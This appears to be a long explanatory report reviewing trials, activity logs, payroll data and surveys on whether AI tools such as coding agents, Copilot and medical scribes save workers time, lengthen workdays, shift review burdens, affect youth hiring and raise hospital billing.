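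METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so these time savings of 90 percent never entered the data. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but they call their data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

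Surveys of developers can't replace trials, because developers' estimates in the first trial were so wrong. Respondents to a later survey by METR (2026) reported that AI made them three times as fast, but METR itself doubts that figure.

Trials can also avoid this problem by recruiting people who have not started using AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave 400 social scientists two free months of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Over six months they started 14 percent more empirical projects than a comparison group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short to finish a paper. The difference in AI use was also modest, since 42 percent of those with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35 percent of the others.

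Faster work can be more demanding. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) studied programmers at the software company SAP. In supervised sessions, moderate use of GitHub Copilot shortened tasks and lowered reported workload, but heavy use reduced both benefits. During ordinary workdays, the same programmers felt more productive when they used AI but reported a higher mental load. They chose when to use it, so they may have saved it for harder problems.

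### Customer service and office work

Customer service produces far more data than programming, because each employee handles many short cases. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in January and February 2024. All had less than a year on the job. About half, chosen at random, received an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. They could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

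Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster, but whole chats were only 1.1 percent shorter. That step took about 36 seconds of an average chat of almost eight minutes, so even a large gain there would barely shorten the chat. The time agents spent typing did not measurably change. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 percent of chats. With or without the assistant, company rules limited which solutions agents could offer.

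The weakest agents gained the most. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, chats became 5.7 percent shorter and ratings rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.3 points and slightly more customers came back within three days. Top agents also responded more slowly when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would increase a top agent's total response time by 9 percent, but these agents used it in 18 percent of chats, so the average increase was closer to 2 percent.

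Alibaba's agents handle between two and three chats at once, which may explain the delay. Top agents who used the assistant seem to have spent more time in other chats, often starting on another customer's problem, although the evidence for this is weaker. They may have used the seconds saved at the start of a chat to take on something else, leaving the first customer waiting later in the chat. Repeat contacts within ten minutes also rose among their customers, which added work.

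Microsoft ran a much broader experiment with its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarizes and drafts emails, documents and meeting notes. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tracked 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months, during a rollout between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half of the workers got the assistant.

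Email changed the most, with workers who got Copilot spending 1.3 fewer hours a week on it, out of almost 12. Those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours, a 31 percent drop. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they did not save the time by neglecting their inboxes. Workers who got the tool also spent 18 fewer minutes a week, on average, on email outside working hours.

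Meetings took as long as before, although people used Copilot most there. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25 percent sooner, in roughly nine days instead of twelve, but this measures elapsed time, not hours of work. Across all documents, the change was not statistically significant. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting.

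It is unclear what workers did with the time they saved on email. Their time in uninterrupted blocks without email rose by about the same amount, but they did not spend significantly more time in Word or produce more documents. The researchers tracked activity in Microsoft's programs, not total working hours, so the workweek may or may not have shortened.

### Gross and net savings compared

In almost every trial, the saving shrinks as the measurement covers more of the job.

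| Source | Narrow measure | Change | Wider measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Writing from a usable draft | −16% | Reading and writing | −3% (may be chance) |
| Lukac and colleagues | Notes drafted by Nabla | about −30% | All notes | −9.5% |
| Ni and colleagues | Identifying the problem | −7.9% | Whole chat | −1.1% |
| Dillon and colleagues | Email, regular users | −31% | Email, all who got Copilot | −11% |

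Replies to patients are the only case here in which gross and net savings differ in the strict sense, because extra reading used up the time saved on writing. The averages for scribes and email are low mainly because people often did not use the tool. At Alibaba, the assistant sped up a small part of each conversation. Forecasters should treat these gaps differently. Low use can disappear within a year or two as people get used to a tool, and later versions may help with more of the job, but the extra reading time is more likely to last.

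The gap can be very large when the first figure is the machine's own speed. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from professional jobs. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. But when the research paper on the test included an expert's time to review each result and redo the failures, GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, a net time saving of 11 to 28 percent. Lijo calculates that even if GPT-5 had never failed, reviewing alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

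Net time can also mislead, because people can reduce it by not checking the AI's work. Lijo describes two analysts who use AI for a report that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft without checking it and finishes in six. A trial that recorded only time would rank the second analyst first. Lijo cites an experiment with a similar result, in which management consultants were given a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. Those with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it.

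Lijo proposes reporting how costly an error would have to be to cancel the saving:

**break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task**

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if the average extra error takes less than ten hours to deal with (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes). That is probably true of a typing mistake in an internal memo, but not of a wrong dose in a patient's record. The trials of scribes and drafted replies report time much more precisely than errors, so they do not provide enough information to calculate this break-even point.

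### What the trials leave out

A trial normally measures the time of the person who has the tool, but the people who receive that person's work may need more time. Patients in San Diego got longer replies, and nobody measured how long patients took to read them or whether they wrote back less often. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on Microsoft's experiment, found that workers with the assistant read their colleagues' documents more often. The comparison group worked at the same firms. If emails written with AI take longer to read, the comparison group spent some of that extra time, which would make Copilot look better than it is.

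Extra work can also appear after a trial ends. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), coding agents made computer science students more productive on two website projects but harmed their understanding of the code. Someone who does not understand a program will probably take longer to fix it later.

In software, the recipient is usually a colleague who reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, and each takes 60 minutes to write and 15 to review. If AI halves the writing time and the team makes twice as many changes, the writers still work 100 hours, but reviewing rises from 25 hours to 50 and the team's total from 125 to 150. A trial that measured only the writers' time would correctly show that AI halved it for each change, but would leave out the extra 25 hours of review.

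*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in completed pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

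The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers later had to undo about the same share of changes as before, so the company may previously have been reviewing more than it needed to. But the share of changes undone is a crude measure of quality, and it would miss flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

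Other companies have had similar problems with review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and has data on 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. None of this evidence comes from randomized trials, and the increase in bugs conflicts with the stable quality that He and colleagues found.

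A trial would miss the order to double output. Volunteers in an experiment usually keep their existing targets, but managers can raise targets once a whole company has the tool. Developers' output did double, as the company wanted, but He and colleagues attribute an increase of only about 46 percent to AI. The rest came from company-wide changes that they could not separate from the effect of AI. Developers also worked on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent.

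## Time logs, payrolls and surveys after AI tools arrived

Activity logs, payroll records and surveys cover more people than trials do, often for longer, and in workplaces where employers are free to change targets, staffing or the number of appointments. But most people in these data chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who chose to use it may already have had different workloads from those who didn't.

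### Clinicians who adopted scribes

Rotenstein and colleagues' comparison of AI scribes at five health systems, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, gives an idea of how much this matters. The adjusted estimates are 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the electronic health record (EHR) per eight scheduled hours, and half a visit more per week. The raw averages are rather different because the adopters were busier from the start.

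| Average per clinician | Adopters, before | Adopters, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per week | 28.2 | 26.8 | 26.3 | 24.5 |
| EHR hours per 8 scheduled hours | 7.36 | 6.77 | 7.03 | 6.87 |
| Documentation hours per 8 scheduled hours | 2.68 | 2.57 | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| EHR hours outside the schedule, per 8 scheduled hours | 3.53 | 3.28 | 3.53 | 3.50 |

In the "after" columns, adopters have 2.3 more visits a week than the others, almost five times the adjusted estimate of the scribe's effect. Their documentation time is only about five minutes lower, which understates the benefit. Only about a third of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits. These clinicians had been even busier beforehand, with 30.2 visits a week. Their documentation time fell by 27 minutes, and their weekly visits rose by one.

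Work outside scheduled hours fell by an estimated 3.1 minutes, with a margin of error from 6.8 minutes less to half a minute more. The reduction was statistically significant in some alternative versions of the analysis, and the main version found a significant reduction of about six minutes for female clinicians. Evening work may therefore have decreased slightly, and a large increase is implausible.

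None of the five institutions required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, but visits still rose by 1.7 percent. If the extra visits take the usual amount of EHR time, a clinician's weekly EHR time falls by about 1.4 percent instead of 3 percent. On the same assumption, roughly one more visit a week would cancel the saving. The added revenue from visits was $167 per clinician per month, so a hospital that pays much more than that for the software has a reason to ask for the extra visit.

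An earlier log study, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, also found no change in after-hours documentation per appointment. But the median time to complete the record of a visit fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3 among clinicians with the scribe, while it rose slightly among those without one. Clinicians with the scribe may have finished more notes on the same day without doing much less work on them.

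The five-system study received money from an endowment, a private gift and a federal agency, and lists no scribe company among its funders. But Rotenstein has sat on an AI advisory board for Augmedix, which sells medical documentation services, according to Mass General Brigham.

### Office workers under monitoring software

The largest logs of office work belong to companies that sell monitoring software. One of them, ActivTrak, records which programs employees use and for how long, and its research arm publishes analyses that its salespeople can use. ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), released in late October, covers 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between April and September. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that AI users' workdays spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours on average, depending on how much they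 used AI, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users.

A span runs from the first activity of the day to the last, including the gaps. If someone works from nine to five and then sends one prompt at half past six, their span grows by 90 minutes but their working time grows by perhaps a minute.

The other problem is that busy people may be more likely to adopt AI, as they were in the scribe study. Suppose an employer has 100 people whose jobs take nine hours a day and 100 whose jobs take seven and a half, and AI changes nobody's hours. If 80 people in the busy jobs and 40 in the others use AI, the users will average 8.5 hours and the non-users just under 7.9. The employer would see a gap of almost 40 minutes even though the tool had no effect on hours. Tech Times UK also objects that the analysis does not establish that AI causes longer days.

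The heaviest AI users may not have the longest days, though they would be expected to if AI lengthened the day. Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools, did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users. But after-hours work made up almost the same share of the day in both groups, 32.3 percent for heavy users and 31.9 percent for non-users. If those are shares of the day's span, heavy users' days lasted about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range for AI users.

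ActivTrak's other results point in different directions. ActivTrak (2025) found that AI users' workdays were only eight minutes longer than non-users'. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), published in the middle of 2026, links deep use of AI to shorter workdays, based on data from 120,620 people at client companies. The most intensive users' workdays spanned 6 hours 46 minutes on average, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for the group below them. But the most intensive users were only 2 percent of the workforce, so they are probably unusual in other ways. ActivTrak's estimate moved from eight minutes to ninety in less than two years, with a shorter day for the most intensive users in between, so the results probably depend mostly on who is in the sample and how ActivTrak groups them.

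Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) tracked 10,584 people for 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their time on email rose by 104 percent, on chat and messaging by 145 percent, and on business management software by 94 percent. ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) reports that time did not fall in any category. Fortune (2026) took the figures to mean that AI is increasing the strain on most employees.

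These increases are too large to be changes in workload. The smallest was 27 percent, so if the categories covered an eight-hour day, that day would have grown to more than ten hours. Yet among all 163,638 employees in ActivTrak's data, four fifths of whom used AI, the average workday in 2025 was 8 hours 44 minutes, nine minutes shorter than two years earlier. The software may have recorded the earlier months less completely, or many of these people may have recently started a new job, and either would raise every category.

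The results on concentration are more believable because ActivTrak compared AI users with non-users. AI users lost 23 minutes of focused time a day, or 9 percent, while non-users' focused time hardly changed. In the autumn data, heavy users worked without interruption for 37.8 minutes at a stretch and light users for 48.2. Much of the switching between programs seems to come from moving text from one to another. People whose AI was built into their main program switched 0.6 times an hour, while those who used it in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. If moving text is the cause, better integration could remove some of the added effort without any change to the AI.

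Gabriela Mauch, an executive at ActivTrak, told the Wall Street Journal that AI frees up capacity, but that this capacity "immediately gets repurposed into doing other work" (Small, 2026, *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*). That would explain why AI doesn't lighten workloads, but logs of program use can't confirm it because they record which programs people had open, not why they were using them.

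### Eight months inside one company

Watching people at work can fill that gap. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing a US technology company of about 200 people that gave its employees broad access to generative AI. She sat in on meetings, tracked how people organized their days and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye and her co-author, Aruna Ranganathan, published early findings in Harvard Business Review. Ye also described the study in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school.

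Ye saw work intensify in three ways. Employees took on tasks that colleagues would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what used to be breaks. They also did several things at once, such as reviewing code or sitting in a meeting while an AI process ran in the background. Often nobody had asked them to do this.

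The first of these changes resembles the manager's switch to typing his own letters, except that here the employee volunteers. It also means that employees can save time on each task but lose that saving by taking on more tasks. The evening prompts are consistent with the longer spans in ActivTrak's logs, and they suggest that the spans may overstate the added hours but still reflect a real loss of rest.

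Employees described momentum and new abilities when they talked about particular moments with the tool, but some said they felt busier and less able to disconnect when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ye worries that the extra output will become the new standard, and that employees will then be expected to keep doing work they took on out of enthusiasm, even in a bad week.

These findings come from one company, in an industry where people tend to like new software. Ye had no similar company without AI to compare it with, and she didn't measure hours. The study is good evidence that these things happen, but we can infer little from it about how often.

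For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Of those who used AI, 79 percent said it had made them more productive, but only 29 percent said it had increased what others expected of them. One likely reason is that employees had adopted the tools on their own. In the EU countries, 65 percent used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organization had formally adopted it, and managers are unlikely to raise targets because of a tool their organization hasn't adopted. If so, the share who face higher expectations will grow as formal adoption catches up. The respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, so they may be keener on technology than their colleagues.

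### How far to trust reported savings

Most estimates of the time AI saves across whole professions come from asking people. A study at the University of California, San Francisco, *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), compared physicians' survey answers with activity logs. It covered 310 physicians who had chosen to use an AI scribe. About three months later, 252 of them answered the survey.

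Of those 252, 86.5 percent said the scribe had reduced their documentation time, and only ten people said it had increased it. Average documentation time in the logs also fell, from 22.2 minutes per scheduled hour to 17.3. There was no comparison group, so some of that fall may have had other causes. In the statistical model, each additional 10 percent of visits with the scribe accounts for about half a minute of the fall. At the average rate of use, 58.7 percent of visits, this comes to roughly three of the five minutes.

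For individual physicians, however, perceived time savings had no significant relationship with the savings recorded in the logs. A physician whose logged time had not changed had a 31 percent chance of giving the most favorable answer, that the scribe "significantly decreases" documentation time. The chance was 43 percent for a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a very large reduction.

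Physicians may feel they are saving time because they no longer have to remember the conversation, even when the note takes just as long to finish. The physicians who actually saved the most time were those who had been slowest at documentation. A hospital that used the survey to decide who could take on more patients would often have picked the wrong people. The average of self-reported time savings can also be wrong. In METR's first trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

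*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. Two of the three institutions belong to a company that sells AI, and the scientists' estimate could easily be too high.

The scientists' answers about their backlog are harder to attribute to enthusiasm. About 41 percent said their list of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests ten. If AI raises these numbers to 15 and 12, the laboratory tests more hypotheses, but its backlog grows by three a month. A longer list doesn't by itself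 add hours, but someone has to decide what to test first, and the staff always have more they could be doing.

Generative AI also both saves programmers work and adds to it. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners at nine organizations. More than half said that generative AI saved them at least four hours a week, but about a third found prompting difficult and time-consuming, and a similar share reported too many rounds of revision. Dasanayake and colleagues could not tell whether total mental workload had gone up or down.

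Averages like these also don't show how few people save much time. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US survey of 38,375 adults from the summer of 2026. Fifty-five percent of workers used AI for work less than once a month, and a third said that it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9 percent who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If that group saves 12 hours each on average, the whole workforce saves at most about two hours per worker a week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. The figure for scientists is therefore a poor guide to the economy, even if it is accurate.

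### Recorded hours and pay

If AI saves people time, their employers' records might show shorter hours, higher pay or both. In Denmark, researchers can check this by linking surveys to administrative records of each person's job. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked the two for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. They surveyed people in late 2023 and again in 2024, then compared how hours and earnings changed for workers with different levels of use and for workplaces with different policies.

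Chatbots saved these workers an average of 3 percent of their time and created some new tasks. Neither earnings nor recorded hours changed measurably in any occupation, and the margin of error ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. An updated version of the paper, which follows people for two years, rules out effects larger than 2 percent. It also finds no effect for heavy users, early adopters or people who reported large gains.

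Three percent of Denmark's standard 37-hour week is a little over an hour. If people had gone home an hour earlier and the records had captured it, Humlum and Vestergaard would have seen recorded hours fall. The hour must have gone into something else at work, possibly more output, new tasks or a slower pace. The newest version of their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports that new AI-related tasks are widespread and that most employers in the exposed occupations run chatbot initiatives, but it still finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours.

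Payrolls, though, generally record only contracted hours and paid overtime, so they miss unpaid work done at home. Time diaries, in which people write down everything they did in a day, include it. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Wei Jiang and co-authors (2025) used American diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI came to work longer hours and have less leisure than people in other occupations. They argue that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and easier for the employer to monitor, and that competition passes most of the benefit to firms and customers, so workers do not get it as free time.

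The diaries don't record who used AI, so exposure is estimated from the tasks in each occupation. The most exposed occupations are largely desk jobs, which also moved home during the pandemic, and remote work may have changed their hours independently of AI. The diaries also end about a year after ChatGPT appeared. The Danish study has better evidence on whether AI caused the changes, while the American study has the better measure of hours. Both findings could be correct if AI mainly adds unpaid work, but that is so far a guess.

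### Young workers

The evidence on hiring is also divided, mostly over workers at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

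French data look similar in one respect. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. These two results are compatible. Suppose a company of 1,000 people replaces the 100 who leave each year, 40 of them with young recruits. If it hires a quarter fewer young recruits, its headcount is only 1 percent lower after a year, a change that is hard to distinguish from chance.

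Canada fits less well. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) describes an analysis by the national statistics agency, which found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people fell too, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI was evidently making it harder for young Canadians to find work, and the same could be true of part of the decline elsewhere.

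The Danish results for early-career jobs are also close to zero. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers and workplaces by how much they use chatbots, whereas Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare jobs by how exposed they are to AI. Comparing jobs picks up anything that happened to the exposed ones after 2022, including the end of a hiring boom in software. Comparing workplaces removes such industry-wide causes, but it would also miss AI's effect if employers stopped hiring juniors in anticipation of AI, whether or not they use it yet. Denmark may also differ from the US and France. The evidence that AI has affected young people's employment in those two countries is suggestive, and the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

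### Why longer days and fewer hires can occur together

AI can give each employee more work and still lead employers to hire fewer people, because hours per worker rise whenever the staff shrinks faster than the total hours needed.

Suppose a team of ten handles 400 cases a week, and each case takes an hour. The manager reads that an AI tool saves 20 percent of that time, so when two people leave, the manager doesn't replace them. But once the team has checked and corrected the tool's output, it saves only 10 percent.

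| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per week | 400 | 400 |
| Hours per case | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total hours needed | 400 | 360 |
| Workers | 10 | 8 |
| Hours per worker | 40 | 45 |

Suppose ten salaried employees each work 40 hours a week, and an AI tool reduces the labor needed for the same output by 10 percent. If the employer cuts two of the jobs, the remaining eight employees must each work 45 hours. The payroll still lists 40 hours each, or 320 in total, so measured output per hour rises by 25 percent, when the real increase is 11 percent.

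A manager can reasonably give current staff more work instead of hiring. A new employee costs money to recruit, train and insure, while an extra evening of work from a salaried employee costs the employer nothing until that person burns out or quits. An employer who is unsure what AI will be able to do next year may also prefer to wait before hiring.

Shifting work from juniors to seniors can have the same result even if nobody leaves. Suppose a junior analyst takes ten hours to draft a report and a senior analyst takes two hours to review it. With AI, the senior analyst produces the report alone in five hours of prompting and checking. Each report now takes the firm five hours of labor instead of 12, but the senior analyst spends five hours on it instead of two. The employer has less reason to hire a junior, and the senior analyst has a longer day. This would match the wider range of tasks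 that Ye observed and the decline in employment that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found among young workers but not older ones.

None of these studies shows both effects in the same workplaces. The Danish research comes closest because it tracks hours and earnings in each workplace. It finds neither effect, though it could have missed unpaid evening work. The combination is also unlikely to last everywhere. The extra five hours cost employers money if the law or a union contract requires overtime pay, which makes hiring attractive again. Some staff will also leave if they can easily find other jobs. The combination can last longest among salaried professionals in a weak job market, who have little choice but to stay.

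## Hospital accounts and insurance claims after digitization

Software can save an employer money even if it gives some staff more work, especially when the employer doesn't pay for the extra hours. Hospital accounts record what a hospital spends, and insurance claims record what it charges. Together they help show whether computers made care cheaper, and for whom.

### Costs before and after electronic records

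RAND had forecast large savings from electronic records, and economists later looked for them in hospitals' accounts. Dranove and colleagues matched a survey of the software each hospital used to the cost reports that hospitals file with Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. Their data run from 1996 to 2009, and most of their analyses cover 2,200 to 3,700 hospitals.

They divided the software into two groups. Basic systems included a central database of patient information, decision support, or electronic forms that replaced faxes and paper. Advanced systems let doctors enter their own orders or write their notes on the computer, which required more training and more changes to their routines.

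The analysis compares each hospital with itself before and after adoption. In simplified form, the equation is:

**log(cost per admission) = hospital effect + year effect + controls + a × recent + b × older + c × (recent × IT) + d × (older × IT)**

The hospital effect removes permanent differences between hospitals, and the year effect removes cost increases that all hospitals shared. "Recent" equals 1 in the first three years after adoption, and "older" equals 1 after that. "IT" equals 1 if the hospital is in an IT-intensive county. These counties are in the top quarter for the share of local firms in industries that make or heavily use information technology, such as finance and communications. The long-run effect of a system is therefore *b* in most counties and *b* + *d* in IT-intensive ones. For basic systems, *b* was +1.7 percent and *d* was −5.1 percent, so costs in IT-intensive counties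 fell by 3.4 percent.

| System | Time since adoption | IT-intensive counties | Other counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | First three years | −0.3% | +1.3% |
| Basic | Later | −3.4% | +1.7% |
| Advanced | First three years | +1.2% | +4.0% |
| Advanced | Later | −2.2% | +3.8% |

The 3.4 percent saving is statistically significant, and so are both increases for advanced systems outside IT-intensive counties. The 2.2 percent saving is borderline significant, and the increases for basic systems could be due to chance. The average hospital spent $61 million a year, so a 3.4 percent saving is about $2 million a year. These costs include depreciation, so they should already reflect most of the price of the software.

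Labor costs per admission followed the same pattern. They were about 4.5 percent lower in IT-intensive counties three or more years after hospitals adopted a basic system, and higher by about as much in other counties after hospitals adopted an advanced one. But the accounts generally exclude physicians' salaries and would not include unpaid evening work in any case, so a hospital could record a saving while its doctors spent longer on their notes.

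Nurses' hours do appear in hospital accounts. Dranove and colleagues cite a study of California hospitals from 1998 to 2007 by Furukawa and co-authors, in which nursing hours per patient day rose by 15 to 26 percent and costs per discharge by 6 to 10 percent after hospitals adopted the software. The rise in nursing hours is hard to reconcile with the timing studies in which computers cut nurses' documentation time per shift. Perhaps hospitals that were hiring more nurses for other reasons also bought software.

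### Why location might matter

Dranove and colleagues gave the same explanation for the pattern in the final version of their paper, published in 2014. The software saves money only after a hospital makes complementary investments, such as adapting the screens to each department, and these cost less where programmers and consultants are easy to hire.

Hospitals that already employed more programmers or ran more software also had a smaller rise in costs during their first three years with an advanced system. After that, this experience made no clear difference, possibly because the other hospitals had hired the people they lacked, which is easier for a hospital than changing the local labor market.

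Hospitals chose when to adopt, so the comparison supports this explanation only if nothing else changed costs around the time of adoption in IT-intensive counties but not in others. If hospitals in those counties tended to buy software during mergers that also closed expensive wards, for example, the savings from the mergers would look like savings from the software.

The data offer some support for the assumption. Costs moved similarly in both kinds of county before adoption and diverged only afterwards. Dranove and colleagues also predicted adoption from factors that should not affect costs directly, such as a hospital's distance from the nearest software vendor. The results pointed in the same direction but were very imprecise.

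Even if the timing is right, the cause may not be IT skills specifically. The gap was even wider between metropolitan areas and the rest of the country, with advanced systems eventually lowering costs by about 2 percent in metropolitan areas and raising them by 7.1 percent elsewhere. Cities also have larger hospitals and more competition, and the study cannot fully separate these factors from the supply of programmers.

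The economist Leila Agha examined how digitization affected both costs and quality of care in a 2014 study of 2.5 million Medicare admissions at 3,900 hospitals from 1998 to 2005. As Dranove and colleagues report, digitization raised billed charges by 1.3 percent at first, and Agha found no savings even five years later. Deaths, complications, adverse drug events and readmissions hardly changed, though patients may have benefited in ways these measures miss.

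By 2017 more than 95 percent of US hospitals had certified software, but *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* still describes the evidence on how it affects cost and quality as mixed.

### How fuller notes start a contest

Higher charges can mean that patients received more care, or that the hospital described the same care in more detail. American insurers pay for office visits on a scale from level 1 to level 5. They pay for most hospital stays by diagnosis, with a higher rate if the patient has complications or other illnesses. Coding intensity is the share of visits billed at the higher-paying levels, or of hospital stays billed as complex.

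*Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) explains how AI can raise coding intensity and provoke a response from insurers. An AI scribe writes down conditions that a busy doctor would have left out. At one cancer practice, diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Other software then searches the notes and laboratory results for anything else the hospital can bill.

Insurers can respond by downcoding, or paying a claim at a lower level than the one billed. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. The doctor's office can accept the lower payment or appeal with the patient's records, and the insurer then has to review them.

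Hospitals are also automating appeals. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents them, promotes this in *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025), which puts providers' cost of adjudicating claims at $25.7 billion in 2023. The technology company Ailevate sponsored the underlying report, according to AHA's *Automation, AI and Claims Management*.

A hypothetical clinic sends an insurer 1,000 claims a month, 300 of them at a high billing level that pays $40 more per claim. With AI, the clinic bills 400 claims at the high level instead of 300. The insurer downcodes a quarter of the high-level claims, and the clinic appeals half of those and wins 80 percent of its appeals. Each appeal takes the clinic 30 minutes and the insurer 20 minutes.

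| | AI only | AI and downcoding |
|---|---|---|
| High-level claims paid | 400 | 340 |
| Clinic's added revenue | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| Clinic's hours on appeals | 0 | 25 |
| Insurer's hours on appeals | 0 | 17 |

At $40 an hour, the 42 hours of appeals cost about $1,700, slightly more than the revenue the clinic gains, and patients receive the same care as before. Yet each side has acted sensibly, since the clinic is still $600 better off after paying its staff and the insurer loses about $2,300 instead of $4,000.

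A clinic that never bought the AI is worse off. If the insurer downcodes a quarter of the clinic's 300 high-level claims, the clinic loses about $1,800 a month even after its successful appeals, so it has a reason to buy the software too. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns of this in *Administrative AI* (2026). Hospitals without such tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent.

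The contest does not have to continue indefinitely. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn downcoding policies after doctors and state regulators objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding with AI.

### How much more doctors and hospitals bill

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, all in the UCSF health system, where the researchers work. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' services. At Medicare's 2025 rates, that is worth $3,044 per physician per year. Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, although UCSF did not require them to see more.

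Most of the added revenue probably came from these extra visits. The data imply roughly ten visits per physician per week, and the value of each visit rose by 0.04 units, so higher billing per visit would explain only about 0.4 of the 1.81 units. The gain at UCSF therefore looks more like rebound than more intensive coding.

Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims. But the data end in April 2025, six months before Cigna's policy began, so they mostly predate the insurers' response. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell whether the higher value per visit reflected more care, more accurate codes or inflated ones.

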